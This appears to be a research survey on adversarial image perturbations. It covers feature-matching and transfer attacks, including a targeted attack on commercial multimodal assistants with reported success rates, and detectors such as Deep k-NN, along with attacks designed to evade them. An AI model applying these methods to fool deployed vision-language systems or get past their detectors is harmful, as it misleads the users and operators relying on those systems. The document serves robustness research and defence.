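Several of these studies also measured how visible ordinary pixel noise is. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge bird photographs attacked with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Viewers did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, but they identified most of the attacked images at 4 and over 80% at 8.

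A casual viewer would probably notice less than the participants, who had seen examples of attacked images beforehand and each saw five versions of the same ten photographs, so they could learn what to look for. Noise is also easy to see against the smooth, blurred backgrounds of many bird photographs. In Xu and colleagues' test, viewers had 2.5 seconds for each image and picked out BIM images 55% of the time at a budget of 5 levels, 73% at 10 and 91% at 20. Both studies suggest that noise from an attack with a pixel budget becomes noticeable between about 4 and 10 levels, depending on the picture and the viewer's attention.

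The usual budget for feature adversaries, 10 levels, is at the upper end of this range. Sabour and colleagues reported negligible visible distortion at that budget, but most viewers in the BIM test noticed sign-gradient noise with almost the same limit. Both findings could be right, because the optimiser for feature adversaries need not push every pixel to the limit and may typically change pixels less than BIM does. But matching thousands of activations may push many pixels to the limit. None of the viewer studies described here included the original feature adversaries. Showing people feature adversaries and BIM images of the same photographs, at the same budget, would settle the question.

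People can also notice the noise without misreading the picture. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which adversarial noise, including PGD's, had no effect on how people categorised images, although scans suggested that their early visual cortex may represent such noise differently. A slightly grainy photograph of a dog that a network calls a car is therefore still an adversarial example, but it would be less useful to an attacker if someone checks the images. For this reason, Redgrave and Czajka argue that perturbations of 1 or 2 levels pose a greater risk than those of 8, which even untrained people can usually spot.

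## Transfer to networks the attacker cannot inspect

Computing a perturbation requires gradients, which an attacker can't calculate without the network's weights, and companies often keep those private. The attacker can still compute the perturbation on another network, called the surrogate, and submit the result to the private one. An example transfers when it succeeds on a network it was not computed for.

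Making a transferred example cause the particular error the attacker wanted is much harder than making it cause any error at all. If a network's errors were chosen at random from the wrong labels, a given wrong label would come up in one error out of nine on CIFAR-10 and one out of 999 on ImageNet.

The original feature adversaries transferred only in the weaker sense that other networks often misclassified them, usually without giving the guide's label. Sabour and colleagues computed adversaries for 100 source-guide pairs on each of their networks and tested them on the others. The attacked networks nearly always gave the guide's label. The other networks misclassified 54% of the adversaries on average, though some of these may be mistakes they would also have made on the unaltered photographs. Later studies avoid this problem by using only images that both networks label correctly.

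The linear example from earlier suggests why the guide's label was lost. The surrogate computes features $Wx$, and the shortest perturbation that closes the gaps $r$ between source and guide is $\eta = W^\top r$. If a second network computes features $Vx$, its features change by

$$V\eta = VW^\top r.$$

The matrix $VW^\top$ measures how much the features of the two networks overlap. If the features are identical, the second network's features also move all the way to the guide's. If they are unrelated, 100 features on a 10,000-pixel image move only about a tenth as far ($\sqrt{100/10{,}000}$), and in a direction unrelated to the guide. A targeted attack therefore needs to find features that the two networks share.

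### The activation attack

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) used feature matching for targeted transfer attacks. They reasoned that networks trained on similar data learn similar intermediate features, so an attack that changes these features in one network should change them in another. Their activation attack has the same objective as Sabour and colleagues' attack, which is to reduce the Euclidean distance between the source's and the guide's activations at one layer. It replaces L-BFGS-B with ten sign-gradient steps that use momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients.

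The strongest baseline used the same kind of step and the same pixel budget, but its objective was the loss on the target label. It had won a 2017 competition for attacks on unknown networks. Because only the objective differs, this comparison isolates the effect of matching features. The results on ResNet-50, at a budget of 0.07 (about 18 brightness levels), were:

| Surrogate and data | Attack | Any error | Chosen label |
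|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Sign-gradient with momentum | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Activation attack | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Sign-gradient with momentum | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Activation attack | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Sign-gradient with momentum | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Activation attack | 80.6% | 2.6% |

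On CIFAR-10, the activation attack's main advantage was greater control over which wrong label the network gave. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, about 82% of the errors it caused were the label the attacker chose, compared with 51% for the baseline.

The activation attack's figures come from whichever layer did best in the tests, while the baseline involved no such selection. This probably inflates the advantage only a little, because for a given surrogate, success varied across layers in much the same way whichever network received the images, so the best layer was not a fluke of one test. Deep layers worked best on DenseNet-121 and middle layers on VGG-19. In both cases, the best layer was one where only images of the same class had similar activations.

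On ImageNet, the result looks much more like the one from Sabour and colleagues. The attack caused many errors, but few produced the chosen label. Much of this failure happened before any transfer. Among examples that produced the chosen label on the surrogate, 8.6% also did so on ResNet-50. Since the rate across all examples was only 2.6%, at most about 30% of them can have worked on the surrogate. For the baseline, both rates were 2.3%, as expected if it nearly always succeeded on the surrogate.

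Inkawhich and colleagues found no layer of the ImageNet surrogate that separated the classes well, so moving towards one guide image may lead close to that image without reaching a region that belongs to its class. They suggested aiming for the centre of the class instead.

### Class features in place of one guide

A year later, the Feature Distribution Attack replaced the guide image with auxiliary networks that recognise the target class's features. Inkawhich and colleagues tested it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a budget of 16 levels, again against the sign-gradient attack with momentum:

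| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50: any error | Chosen label | ResNet-50 to VGG-19: any error | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-gradient with momentum | 45.5% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 1.3% |
| Feature Distribution Attack | 64.3% | 18.1% | 54.6% | 6.9% |
| Same, also lowering the source class | 91.9% | 23.4% | 85.3% | 10.2% |
| Same as the second row, also rewarding distance from the source's features | 81.7% | 30.9% | 78.9% | 15.9% |

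The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the choice of attack. In a smaller test with ten classes, the best attack computed on VGG-19 produced the chosen label 2.3% of the time, compared with 34% for the best attack computed on DenseNet-121.

The most successful version adds a reward for moving the representation away from its starting point. The reward has a weight of only one millionth, but it probably matters once the auxiliary network gives the target class a probability close to one. By then the main term has hardly any gradient left, and a sign step takes its direction from whatever gradient remains. The version that transferred best therefore does less to make the features imitate natural data, although the study did not measure how natural the resulting features were.

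Intermediate layers again worked best. Inkawhich and colleagues propose that early layers do not yet represent classes, while late layers process them in ways specific to one network. Later in 2020, the group extended the approach to several layers at once. All this work concerned convolutional classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and it is now mainly of historical interest because the systems most people use today describe images in words.

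### Commercial multimodal models

A multimodal language model usually contains an image encoder, a network that turns an image into one or more lists of numbers called embeddings. The language model processes these embeddings together with text. It has no list of classes to attack, but an attacker can choose a guide image and try to make the model describe it instead of the source image. The encoders inside commercial models are private, but many public encoders exist, and training on similar data may have given the public and private encoders similar features.

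Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, built their attack on five public networks. Three are versions of CLIP, which learned to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. For each surrogate $f_m$, the attack reduces a distance $D_m$ between the features of the perturbed source and those of the guide:

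$$\min_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{m=1}^{5} D_m\big(f_m(x_s+\eta),\,f_m(x_g)\big).$$

When the attack uses one network and a squared Euclidean distance, its objective is the one Sabour and colleagues published a decade earlier, but the attack now takes sign-gradient steps.

The new distance has one part that compares the embeddings summarising each whole image and another that compares groups of local patches, with less weight on groups that have no good counterpart in the guide. The attack also averages its gradients over brighter, darker and differently tinted copies of the image, so the perturbation depends less on exact pixel values.

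Matching the guide in several encoders requires a larger change to the image. In the linear example, matching 100 features on a 10,000-pixel image took an average change of about 6 levels. Matching 100 features in each of five networks takes about 14 levels if the networks share none of them, and less if they overlap. Jia and colleagues allowed up to 16 levels. Under a fixed budget, the optimisation favours shared features, because a change that brings the image closer to the guide in several encoders helps more than one that does so in a single encoder.

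The attack was tested on five commercial models in August 2026, using the same 1,000 source-guide pairs for each model. MPCAttack, an earlier method that also matches features, was the strongest baseline on average.

| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
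| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The average gain is 21.5 percentage points, and most of it comes from the three GPT models. Both methods match features, so the gain shows how much the details of feature matching matter, not that feature attacks beat label attacks.

Jia and colleagues had each commercial model describe the perturbed image and the guide in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. Its instructions defined a score between 0.5 and 0.7 as the same subject from a different perspective or with details missing, so a success shows only that the model named roughly the right subject. GPT-4o saw only the descriptions and was instructed to tolerate extra information, so a description that mentioned both the guide's subject and the source's could pass.

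False matches seem rare, though. On six slightly older commercial models, two weak attacks scored 0.1% and 0.6% under the same judge. If GPT-4o often found similarities that were not there, these rates would have been higher.

In the same study, newer models did not consistently resist the attack better than older ones. The attack averaged 75.0% success on the six older models, compared with 58.9% for MPCAttack. Its success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on the GPT-5.6 models, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. But it rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack still worked on the newer versions, though these figures may not hold for later releases.

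Further tests used only 100 pairs. Every method scored about ten points higher on these than on the full 1,000, so the results are useful only for comparing variants with each other. On the six older models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. Its success rate fell to 69.2% without the comparison of local patches and to 67.5% without the altered copies. Matching one summary embedding per surrogate therefore achieves most of the attack's success.

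Ordinary image processing weakened the attack without stopping it. JPEG compression of the perturbed images lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%.

Jia and colleagues describe such perturbations as imperceptible, but a budget of 16 levels is above the range in which viewers in other studies began to notice noise. The three images whose quality they report had an average PSNR of 30.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7 levels. A person would still recognise the source image but might well notice that it looks grainy.

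### Manifold anchoring

One popular explanation for failed transfer is that the perturbation moves the image off the data manifold. All image networks learn from natural images, so they should roughly agree on how to classify them. Far from the manifold, each network may divide up the space differently, so a perturbation could cross the surrogate's boundary between two classes without crossing any other network's. If this explanation is right, an attack that stays near natural data should transfer better.

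Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, designed an attack around this argument. Before the surrogate evaluates a perturbed image, an operator $P$ modifies it, with the aim of moving it back towards the manifold. The attack raises the loss

$$L\big(S(P[x+\eta]),\,y\big),$$

where $S$ is the surrogate and $y$ the correct label. It remains a label attack with sign-gradient steps. A separate stage looks for a good starting perturbation, using several slightly altered copies of the surrogate so that the result does not depend too closely on one set of weights.

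The operators are only substitutes for an exact projection onto the manifold. The default one shrinks the image slightly and enlarges it again, which blurs the finest detail. Others reduce the number of brightness levels, filter out high frequencies, or pass the image through a denoising network or a diffusion model. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of about 8 levels, the average error rates on 12 other networks were:

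| Attack | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| PGD | 15.2% |
| PGD with the new starting point, no operator | 20.0% |
| Same, with a denoising network | 21.3% |
| Same, with OFA-S, a compact diffusion model | 25.4% |
| Same, with a frequency filter | 25.9% |
| Same, with fewer brightness levels | 28.6% |
| Same, with resizing | 28.6% |
| Same, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.7% |
| Same, with Tiny-SD, another diffusion model | 33.1% |

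Resizing without the new starting point reached 20.2%. Each half of the method therefore adds about five points, and together they add over 13.

These are real gains in transfer, since the networks classified all 5,000 source images correctly. But success varied widely between networks. With resizing, the full method fooled DenseNet on 70.0% of images and ConViT, a transformer (a different type of network from the surrogate), on only 7.6%. The gains were also mostly in untargeted errors. When Liu and colleagues aimed for a chosen label, average success stayed below 3% for every combination of methods they tried.

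The table gives the manifold explanation mixed support. Two of the diffusion models did best, as expected if training on natural images were what mattered. But a denoising network and another diffusion model, both also trained on images, did worse than resizing. Reducing the number of brightness levels did as well as resizing, although it tends to produce visible bands that smooth areas of a photograph would not have.

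A simpler explanation that fits most of these results is that each operator removes or scrambles some fine detail, which keeps the perturbation from relying on patterns that affect only the surrogate. An older attack does something similar by randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, with no reference to a manifold. In the same study it reached 31.7% by itself, more than PGD with the full anchoring method and resizing. Adding anchoring to it raised the rate to 43.8%, so anchoring contributes something beyond random resizing, but that benefit need not come from closeness to natural data.

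The attack also applies the operator only to the copy of the image that it feeds to the surrogate when computing gradients. The finished example is the source plus the perturbation, without the operator's correction, so even a perfect projection would not guarantee that the finished image lies on the manifold.

Liu and colleagues measured how far the perturbations moved the internal features of the surrogate and of the other networks, and found that the two moved together more consistently with anchoring. This is good evidence that the perturbations affect shared features, but the study only assumes that its operators reduce distance from the manifold. One could test this assumption by scoring the finished images with a separate model of natural images and checking whether the operators with the best scores also transfer best.

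For the activation attack, Inkawhich and colleagues made a cruder measurement, but they made it on the finished images. They calculated how far each image had moved in total and how far along the two directions in which clean CIFAR-10 images vary most. Attacks on layers that transferred well tended to produce images that had moved less in total but further along these two directions, so less of their movement lay outside the plane the directions define. The manifold explanation predicts this, but two straight directions out of 3,072 are a very rough stand-in for the manifold, and Inkawhich and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

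### GapAttack and the position of an embedding

CLIP and similar encoders embed images and texts in one shared space, but in separate regions. An attacker who wants an image to be assigned to some class can move its embedding towards that of the text "A photo of a [class]". The better the two embeddings match, the closer the image's embedding gets to the text region, where the embeddings of natural images do not lie.

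Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, tested whether avoiding this drift makes the attack more effective. They averaged the embeddings of clean images and those of texts, and took the direction $\hat g$ from the first average to the second. If $u$ is the embedding of the perturbed image and $v$ that of the target text, the attack maximises

$$\langle u,v\rangle+\lambda\,\langle v-u,\,\hat g\rangle.$$

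The first term rewards similarity to the text, and the second rewards staying on the image side. Sawai and Zhou chose $\lambda$ so that the perturbed images had the same average position along $\hat g$ as clean images.

In GapAttack, the attacker knows the encoder completely but doesn't know the programs that use its embeddings, such as a captioner that turns them into sentences. Transfer to these programs is easier than transfer to an unknown encoder. The pixel budget was also very large, at 32 levels.

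On 350 ImageNet-style photographs, GapAttack produced a caption related to the target class in 57.4% of cases, compared with 44.0% when the attack only maximised similarity to the text. A caption counted as related if the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, that matched it best. Clean images met this criterion 2.0% of the time. Replacing $\hat g$ with a random direction lowered the rate to 37.1%, so the direction of the second term matters, not just its presence. Each attack's rate is for the degree of similarity to the text at which it did best, selected after the fact.

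Sawai and Zhou also trained a captioner on text embeddings, and it too was easier to fool from the image side (72.0%) than from the text side (57.4%). The image side's advantage is therefore not fully explained by captioners working best with embeddings that resemble their training data. The benefit also varied by task. With ImageBind, a second encoder, GapAttack improved captioning and image generation at every level of similarity in the main comparison, but it did worse than the simpler attack at five of nine levels when the task was to retrieve a matching photograph.

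Unlike the anchoring study, GapAttack compares its results with natural data, in representation space. But it compares only the average position along one direction, $\hat g$, and the smaller of the two encoders has 512 dimensions. An embedding can be typical of natural data along $\hat g$ and still be far from it in other directions.

Sawai and Zhou also found evidence that the perturbed images remain unusual. They slightly altered each image, for example by blurring, rotating or compressing it, and compared its embedding before and after. On ImageBind, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for clean images, 0.38 for GapAttack's images and 0.32 for images from the attack that ignored position. A defender could therefore detect GapAttack's images by how much their embeddings change, without looking at where the embeddings lie.

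## Whether the internal representations look natural

GapAttack's images had embeddings in a typical position along one direction, but were unusual in other ways. Sabour and colleagues made the broader claim that the representations of feature adversaries are inliers, meaning that a test comparing them with the representations of similar natural images finds no difference. This is stronger than claiming that they are close to the guide's representation, because a representation could be very close to the guide's and still differ from it in a way that no photograph would produce.

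The claim matters for defence, because many detectors look for adversarial examples among unusual representations.

### Similarity to the guide

At CaffeNet's FC7 layer, the adversary was often the guide's nearest neighbour. It was much closer to the guide than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. It had also moved far from its source. With a budget of 10, only 8% of adversaries were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average.

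Distances can be misleading when some regions of representation space are more crowded than others, so Sabour and colleagues also compared nearest neighbours. For 100 source-guide pairs per network, they found the three training images closest to the guide and the three closest to the adversary, leaving out the guide itself. They counted how many images appeared on both lists.

A related test measures how isolated each image is by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours. The image is then ranked by that distance among all training images of the same class. The last column below gives the median difference between the adversary's rank and the guide's, in percentage points.

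| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared | Median rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 71% | 95% | −6.0 |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% | −5.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% | −1.9 |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% | −3.3 |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes | 91% | 100% | −1.2 |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% | −1.3 |

The differences in rank are typically small, although one CaffeNet adversary differed from its guide by 65 points. If the ranking runs from the smallest distance to the largest, the negative signs mean that adversaries were slightly less isolated than their guides, whereas outliers would be more isolated.

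An attack that minimises the distance to the guide should score well on all these measures, so good scores mainly show that the optimisation worked. Two further tests measure naturalness more directly.

### Likelihood and angular consistency

Both tests start from the 20 natural images whose representations are closest to the guide's. Fifteen of them, chosen at random, serve as reference points. The other five are "close" neighbours for comparison, and the 41st to 50th nearest images are "far" neighbours. If the adversary scores like these natural images, it counts as an inlier.

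The likelihood test fits a Gaussian distribution to the reference points by probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA). This method learns a few main directions of variation and assigns one shared variance to all the others. Sabour and colleagues centred the Gaussian on the guide's representation $g$ and compared log-likelihoods. With $C$ as the covariance matrix, the score of a representation $z$ is

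$$\log p(z)-\log p(g)=-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-g)^\top C^{-1}(z-g).$$

The score is zero at the guide and negative everywhere else. It falls quickly in directions where the reference points hardly vary. The model fit the adversaries well at FC7 and the last pooling layer. The results were very similar when the guides came from images the network had not trained on, so they do not depend on how the network processes memorised images.

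The other test avoids assuming that the neighbourhood is nearly flat. From each of the $k$ reference points $x_i$, it compares the direction to the guide with the direction to the point being tested:

$$\Omega(z,g)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\langle x_i-z,\;x_i-g\rangle}{\lVert x_i-z\rVert\,\lVert x_i-g\rVert}.$$

Each term is the cosine of an angle, so the maximum score is 1, which a point reaches if it coincides with the guide. From a point far from the manifold, all the reference points would lie in roughly the same direction, and the score would be lower. The adversaries again scored like inliers.

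However, an adversary close to the guide can score well on both tests even if it differs from the guide in an unnatural direction. Suppose the reference points lie at distance 1 from the guide, and an adversary lies at distance 0.2 in a direction at right angles to all of them. Its angular consistency is 0.98, while a natural neighbour at distance 1, also at right angles to the reference points, would score only 0.71. The adversary scores as more natural than a real photograph, even if no photograph ever varies in that adversary's direction. A fairer comparison would use natural images at the same distance from the guide, such as slightly cropped or recompressed copies of it.

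The likelihood test can also miss unusual displacements because it uses only 15 reference points. These define at most 14 directions of variation, while FC7 has 4,096 activations. The model assumes the same variance in all the remaining directions, though natural representations probably vary much more in some than in others. If the shared standard deviation is 0.1 but the true one in some direction is 0.01, a displacement of 0.1 in that direction is ten standard deviations from normal, but only one under the model. These tests are good evidence that feature adversaries are not gross outliers, but they could easily miss a small, systematic difference.

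### Label attacks and single sign steps

The same tests do separate feature adversaries from other attacks. Sabour and colleagues first applied them to label adversaries optimised with Szegedy and colleagues' method. A label adversary has no guide, so they centred the Gaussian on the natural image with the nearest representation. The label adversaries fit the Gaussian poorly, and their isolation ranks had little relation to those of their nearest neighbours, whereas for feature adversaries the two ranks were closely related.

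A single sign step, whether aimed at the guide's features or at a wrong label, also produced representations that fitted the local Gaussian less well than those from the optimised feature attack. Of the four combinations of objective and method, only the optimised feature attack produced representations that looked natural. The paper shows these comparisons in plots and gives no summary number for the size of the gap.

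Sabour and colleagues also counted which units were active, meaning above zero. The table shows the overlap between the source and each adversary, which is the number of units active in both divided by the number active in either:

| CaffeNet layer | Feature adversary | Optimised label adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolution | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolution | 33% | 70% |
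| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the share of active units changed by no more than about two percentage points on average, so the feature attack must have switched some units off and others on rather than just adding activity. At FC7 the share changed more, by 7 points for feature adversaries and 13 for label adversaries.

Low overlap with the source does not by itself make a representation natural. If every image activated a random fifth of the units, two unrelated photographs would overlap by about 11%. Feature adversaries overlap with their sources by 12% at FC7, which is close to what we would expect if their representations no longer resembled the source at all. The label adversary keeps a good part of the source's activity but receives another class's label. Real photographs may rarely produce such a mixture, which could be why the Gaussian fits it badly.

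### The objective and the quality of the optimisation

One sign step towards the guide's features probably fails to produce a natural-looking representation because it stops short of those features or misses them. The step relies on the gradient at the source, which is unreliable over that distance. A representation partway between a car's and a dog's need not resemble that of any photograph. The feature objective's target is a natural representation, so the attack has to get close to it before the result looks natural.

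More optimisation does not make the internal representations produced by label attacks look natural. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten adversarial versions of every image in ImageNet's validation set, 500,000 in all. They aimed each version at one of the ten labels with the lowest predicted probabilities, and optimised it for 10 to 20 steps against AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together.

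The adversarial images' representations moved towards the target class. At the last convolutional layer, their average distance from real images of that class was 0.73 to 0.80 times the usual distance between the source and target classes. Individual units showed the same shift. For example, one unit in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs, but among the adversarial images it responded mostly to other objects that the network misclassified as birds.

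Even so, most of the representations remained unusual for the class they imitated. Dong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the training images of each class and scored every image under the Gaussian for its predicted label. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial image scores as more unusual than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUC was 0.82 for AlexNet, 0.85 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-18.

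The objective therefore seems to matter more than the optimisation, though a feature attack also needs good optimisation to reach its target. The comparison is imperfect because Dong and colleagues' attack had to fool three networks and keep the l2 distance small, and their Gaussian described a whole class instead of one guide's neighbourhood. They also did not test feature adversaries. Running the same tests on BIM and its feature-matching counterpart would separate the effects of the objective and the optimisation much better.

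### Detectors that look for outliers

A detector of this type scores how unusual a representation is and rejects the image if the score is too extreme. Such detectors rely on the assumption that the further a sample lies from clean data in representation space, the more likely it is to be adversarial, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. Four scores are common. In the formulas below, $z$ is the representation being tested, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are clean representations, and $r_j$ is the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest clean neighbour.

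- **Nearest-neighbour distance** is the average of $r_1,\dots,r_k$.
- **Kernel density** estimates how crowded the region around $z$ is. It equals $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j K(z-z_j)$, where $K$ is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby points the most weight. Low values are suspicious.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID) is $\big(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\big)^{-1}$. It is high when the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the $k$-th.
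- **Mahalanobis distance** is $\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of clean data.

LID can reveal an off-manifold point because the nearby parts of a surface are all at similar distances from a point well above it. Similar distances bring the logarithms in the formula closer to zero, which raises the LID. It is 10 if the logarithms average −0.1 and 50 if they average −0.02.

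Mahalanobis distance measures each displacement relative to the natural variation in its direction. A shift of 1 is negligible where clean data have a standard deviation of 10, but very large where the standard deviation is 0.01. Sabour and colleagues' likelihood score uses the same formula, but centres it on the guide and estimates the covariance from 15 neighbours. A detector can estimate the covariance from thousands of images, so it can detect deviations that the local model averages out.

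Zhang and colleagues build on an earlier detector that gives each class its own mean but uses one covariance matrix for all classes. Their version gives each class its own covariance matrix and leaves out suspicious training examples when estimating it. It first applies a random projection to reduce the number of dimensions, which makes the estimates more stable. The projection also mixes directions of high and low variance, so it might hide some of the small deviations that make Mahalanobis distance useful.

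### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (DkNN), a defence that compares labels as well as distances. At every layer, it finds the 75 training images whose representations are closest to the input's and looks up their labels. It predicts the label with the most support across all layers. An adversarial image of a panda, for example, might have mostly pandas as neighbours in the early layers and school buses in the later ones.

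DkNN also gives each prediction a credibility score. It counts the neighbours with a different label, then computes the share of held-out clean images with at least as many. This can be a strict standard because, on handwritten digits, nearly all of the 300 neighbours used for a four-layer network usually agree. In one later experiment, credibility fell to 0.275 when only about 2% of the neighbours, or roughly six, disagreed.

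Papernot and McDaniel tested three label attacks on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Besides FGSM and BIM, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest l2 change that produces a wrong label. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images without and with DkNN:

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
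| FGSM | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| BIM | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

DkNN often recovers the correct label after a Carlini–Wagner attack but rarely after BIM, although both fool the plain network almost equally well. The Carlini–Wagner attack carefully minimises the perturbation, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where the nearest training examples still mostly belong to the correct class. BIM keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, and Papernot and McDaniel suspect that its images pick up some characteristics of the wrong class. Better optimisation therefore brings a representation closer to natural data only if the objective favours moving it there.

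Credibility was low for most of the successful attacks, including BIM. An attacker who knows about DkNN could try to raise credibility by imitating natural representations, so the researchers also tested feature adversaries. They attacked the first layer, since an exact match there would carry through to every later layer. Each image's guide was the image from another class with the most similar first-layer representation.

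The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with ε = 0.3 (about 77 brightness levels) and on 70.0% of SVHN images with ε = 0.1 (about 26). Papernot and McDaniel replied that the successful attacks had "altered some semantics", leaving pictures that were ambiguous or showed the wrong digit. They support this with sample images and did not study how people read them. Their explanation is still plausible, because perturbations this large can redraw parts of a small digit, and matching an early layer requires making the image look more like the guide.

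### A stronger attack on the same defence

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker used the wrong objective. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that matching one guide at the first layer is stricter than necessary. DkNN counts votes, so the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class. They chose 75 training images $x_i$ from one wrong class and minimised

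$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\sigma\big(\lVert\phi_k(x_i)-\phi_k(x+\eta)\rVert_2-t_k\big).$$

Here $t_k$ is the typical distance at layer $k$ within which a training image counts as a neighbour, and $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. Once a training image is well within that distance, moving closer to it gains almost nothing, so the attack can concentrate on images that do not yet count as neighbours.

On MNIST with ε = 0.2, the feature-adversary attack left DkNN with 88.9% accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack reduced it to 17.4%, and to zero at ε = 0.3. They found that l-infinity-bounded perturbations usually spread over the whole image without noticeably changing its meaning, though a few digits became ambiguous. So the reply that successful attacks change the image's meaning does not hold in general for DkNN's predictions.

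It holds better for credibility, where most of the new adversarial examples scored below 0.1. Rejecting every input below that score would still let through 28% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.2 and 43% at ε = 0.3, and would lower accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. But the attack did not try to maximise credibility.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, did try this with an improved attack that updates its list of neighbours as the image changes:

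| Target and requirement | Average l2 distance | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, wrong label | 1.40 | 13 levels |
| DkNN, wrong label | 1.75 | 16 levels |
| Adversarially trained network, wrong label | 2.83 | 26 levels |
| DkNN, credibility of at least 0.275 | 3.39 | 31 levels |
| DkNN, maximum credibility | 4.03 | 37 levels |

DkNN was harder to fool than an ordinary network but easier than an adversarially trained one. Reaching high credibility took much larger changes, which were clearly visible and contained content from the target class. This partly supports Papernot and McDaniel, at least for MNIST, though Sitawarin and Wagner caution that a better attack might achieve this with smaller changes.

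These results are consistent with the tests on CaffeNet, because high credibility requires neighbours of the wrong class at every layer, including the first, but Sabour and colleagues' adversaries imitate the guide only from a late layer onwards. Similarly, in one of Sitawarin and Wagner's illustrated examples, the attacked digit's neighbours were mostly from its true class at the first layer and almost entirely from the wrong class at the last.

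### Attacks tailored to the detector

A detector that catches existing attacks may be relying on a side effect that those attacks were not designed to avoid. An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the attack's objective and search for an image that fools the network and looks ordinary to the detector. Sitawarin and Wagner note that such attacks have beaten many detectors that rely on hidden-layer statistics, including kernel density detectors.

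Ordinary adversarial examples tend to have unusual internal representations, but they don't have to. Adding a detector's score to the objective turns a label attack into a kind of feature-space attack, which aims for a representation that is typical by that score instead of one that matches a guide image. Another score, or the same score at another layer, may still flag the image unless the attacker includes it too.

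### GeoDetect

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues applied the four scores to vision-language models in *GeoDetect* (July 2026) and concluded that attacks push embeddings off the clean manifold. They studied two versions of CLIP, as well as ALBEF and TCL, which add a network that fuses image and text. Clean embeddings in these models vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, and this imbalance is greater than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

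Two measurements on CLIP directly support the conclusion. Adversarial embeddings had more of their length than clean ones in the directions that clean data use least. The ten main directions of clean variation also reconstructed adversarial embeddings less accurately than clean ones.

The researchers also argue mathematically that an adversarial embedding is, on average, further from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is. Being off the manifold is not enough to guarantee this. For example, the centre of a circle of radius 1 is off the circle, but its average distance to points on the circle is 1, while two random points on the circle are 1.27 apart on average. The argument therefore depends on extra assumptions about how attacks move embeddings, so the measurements are better evidence.

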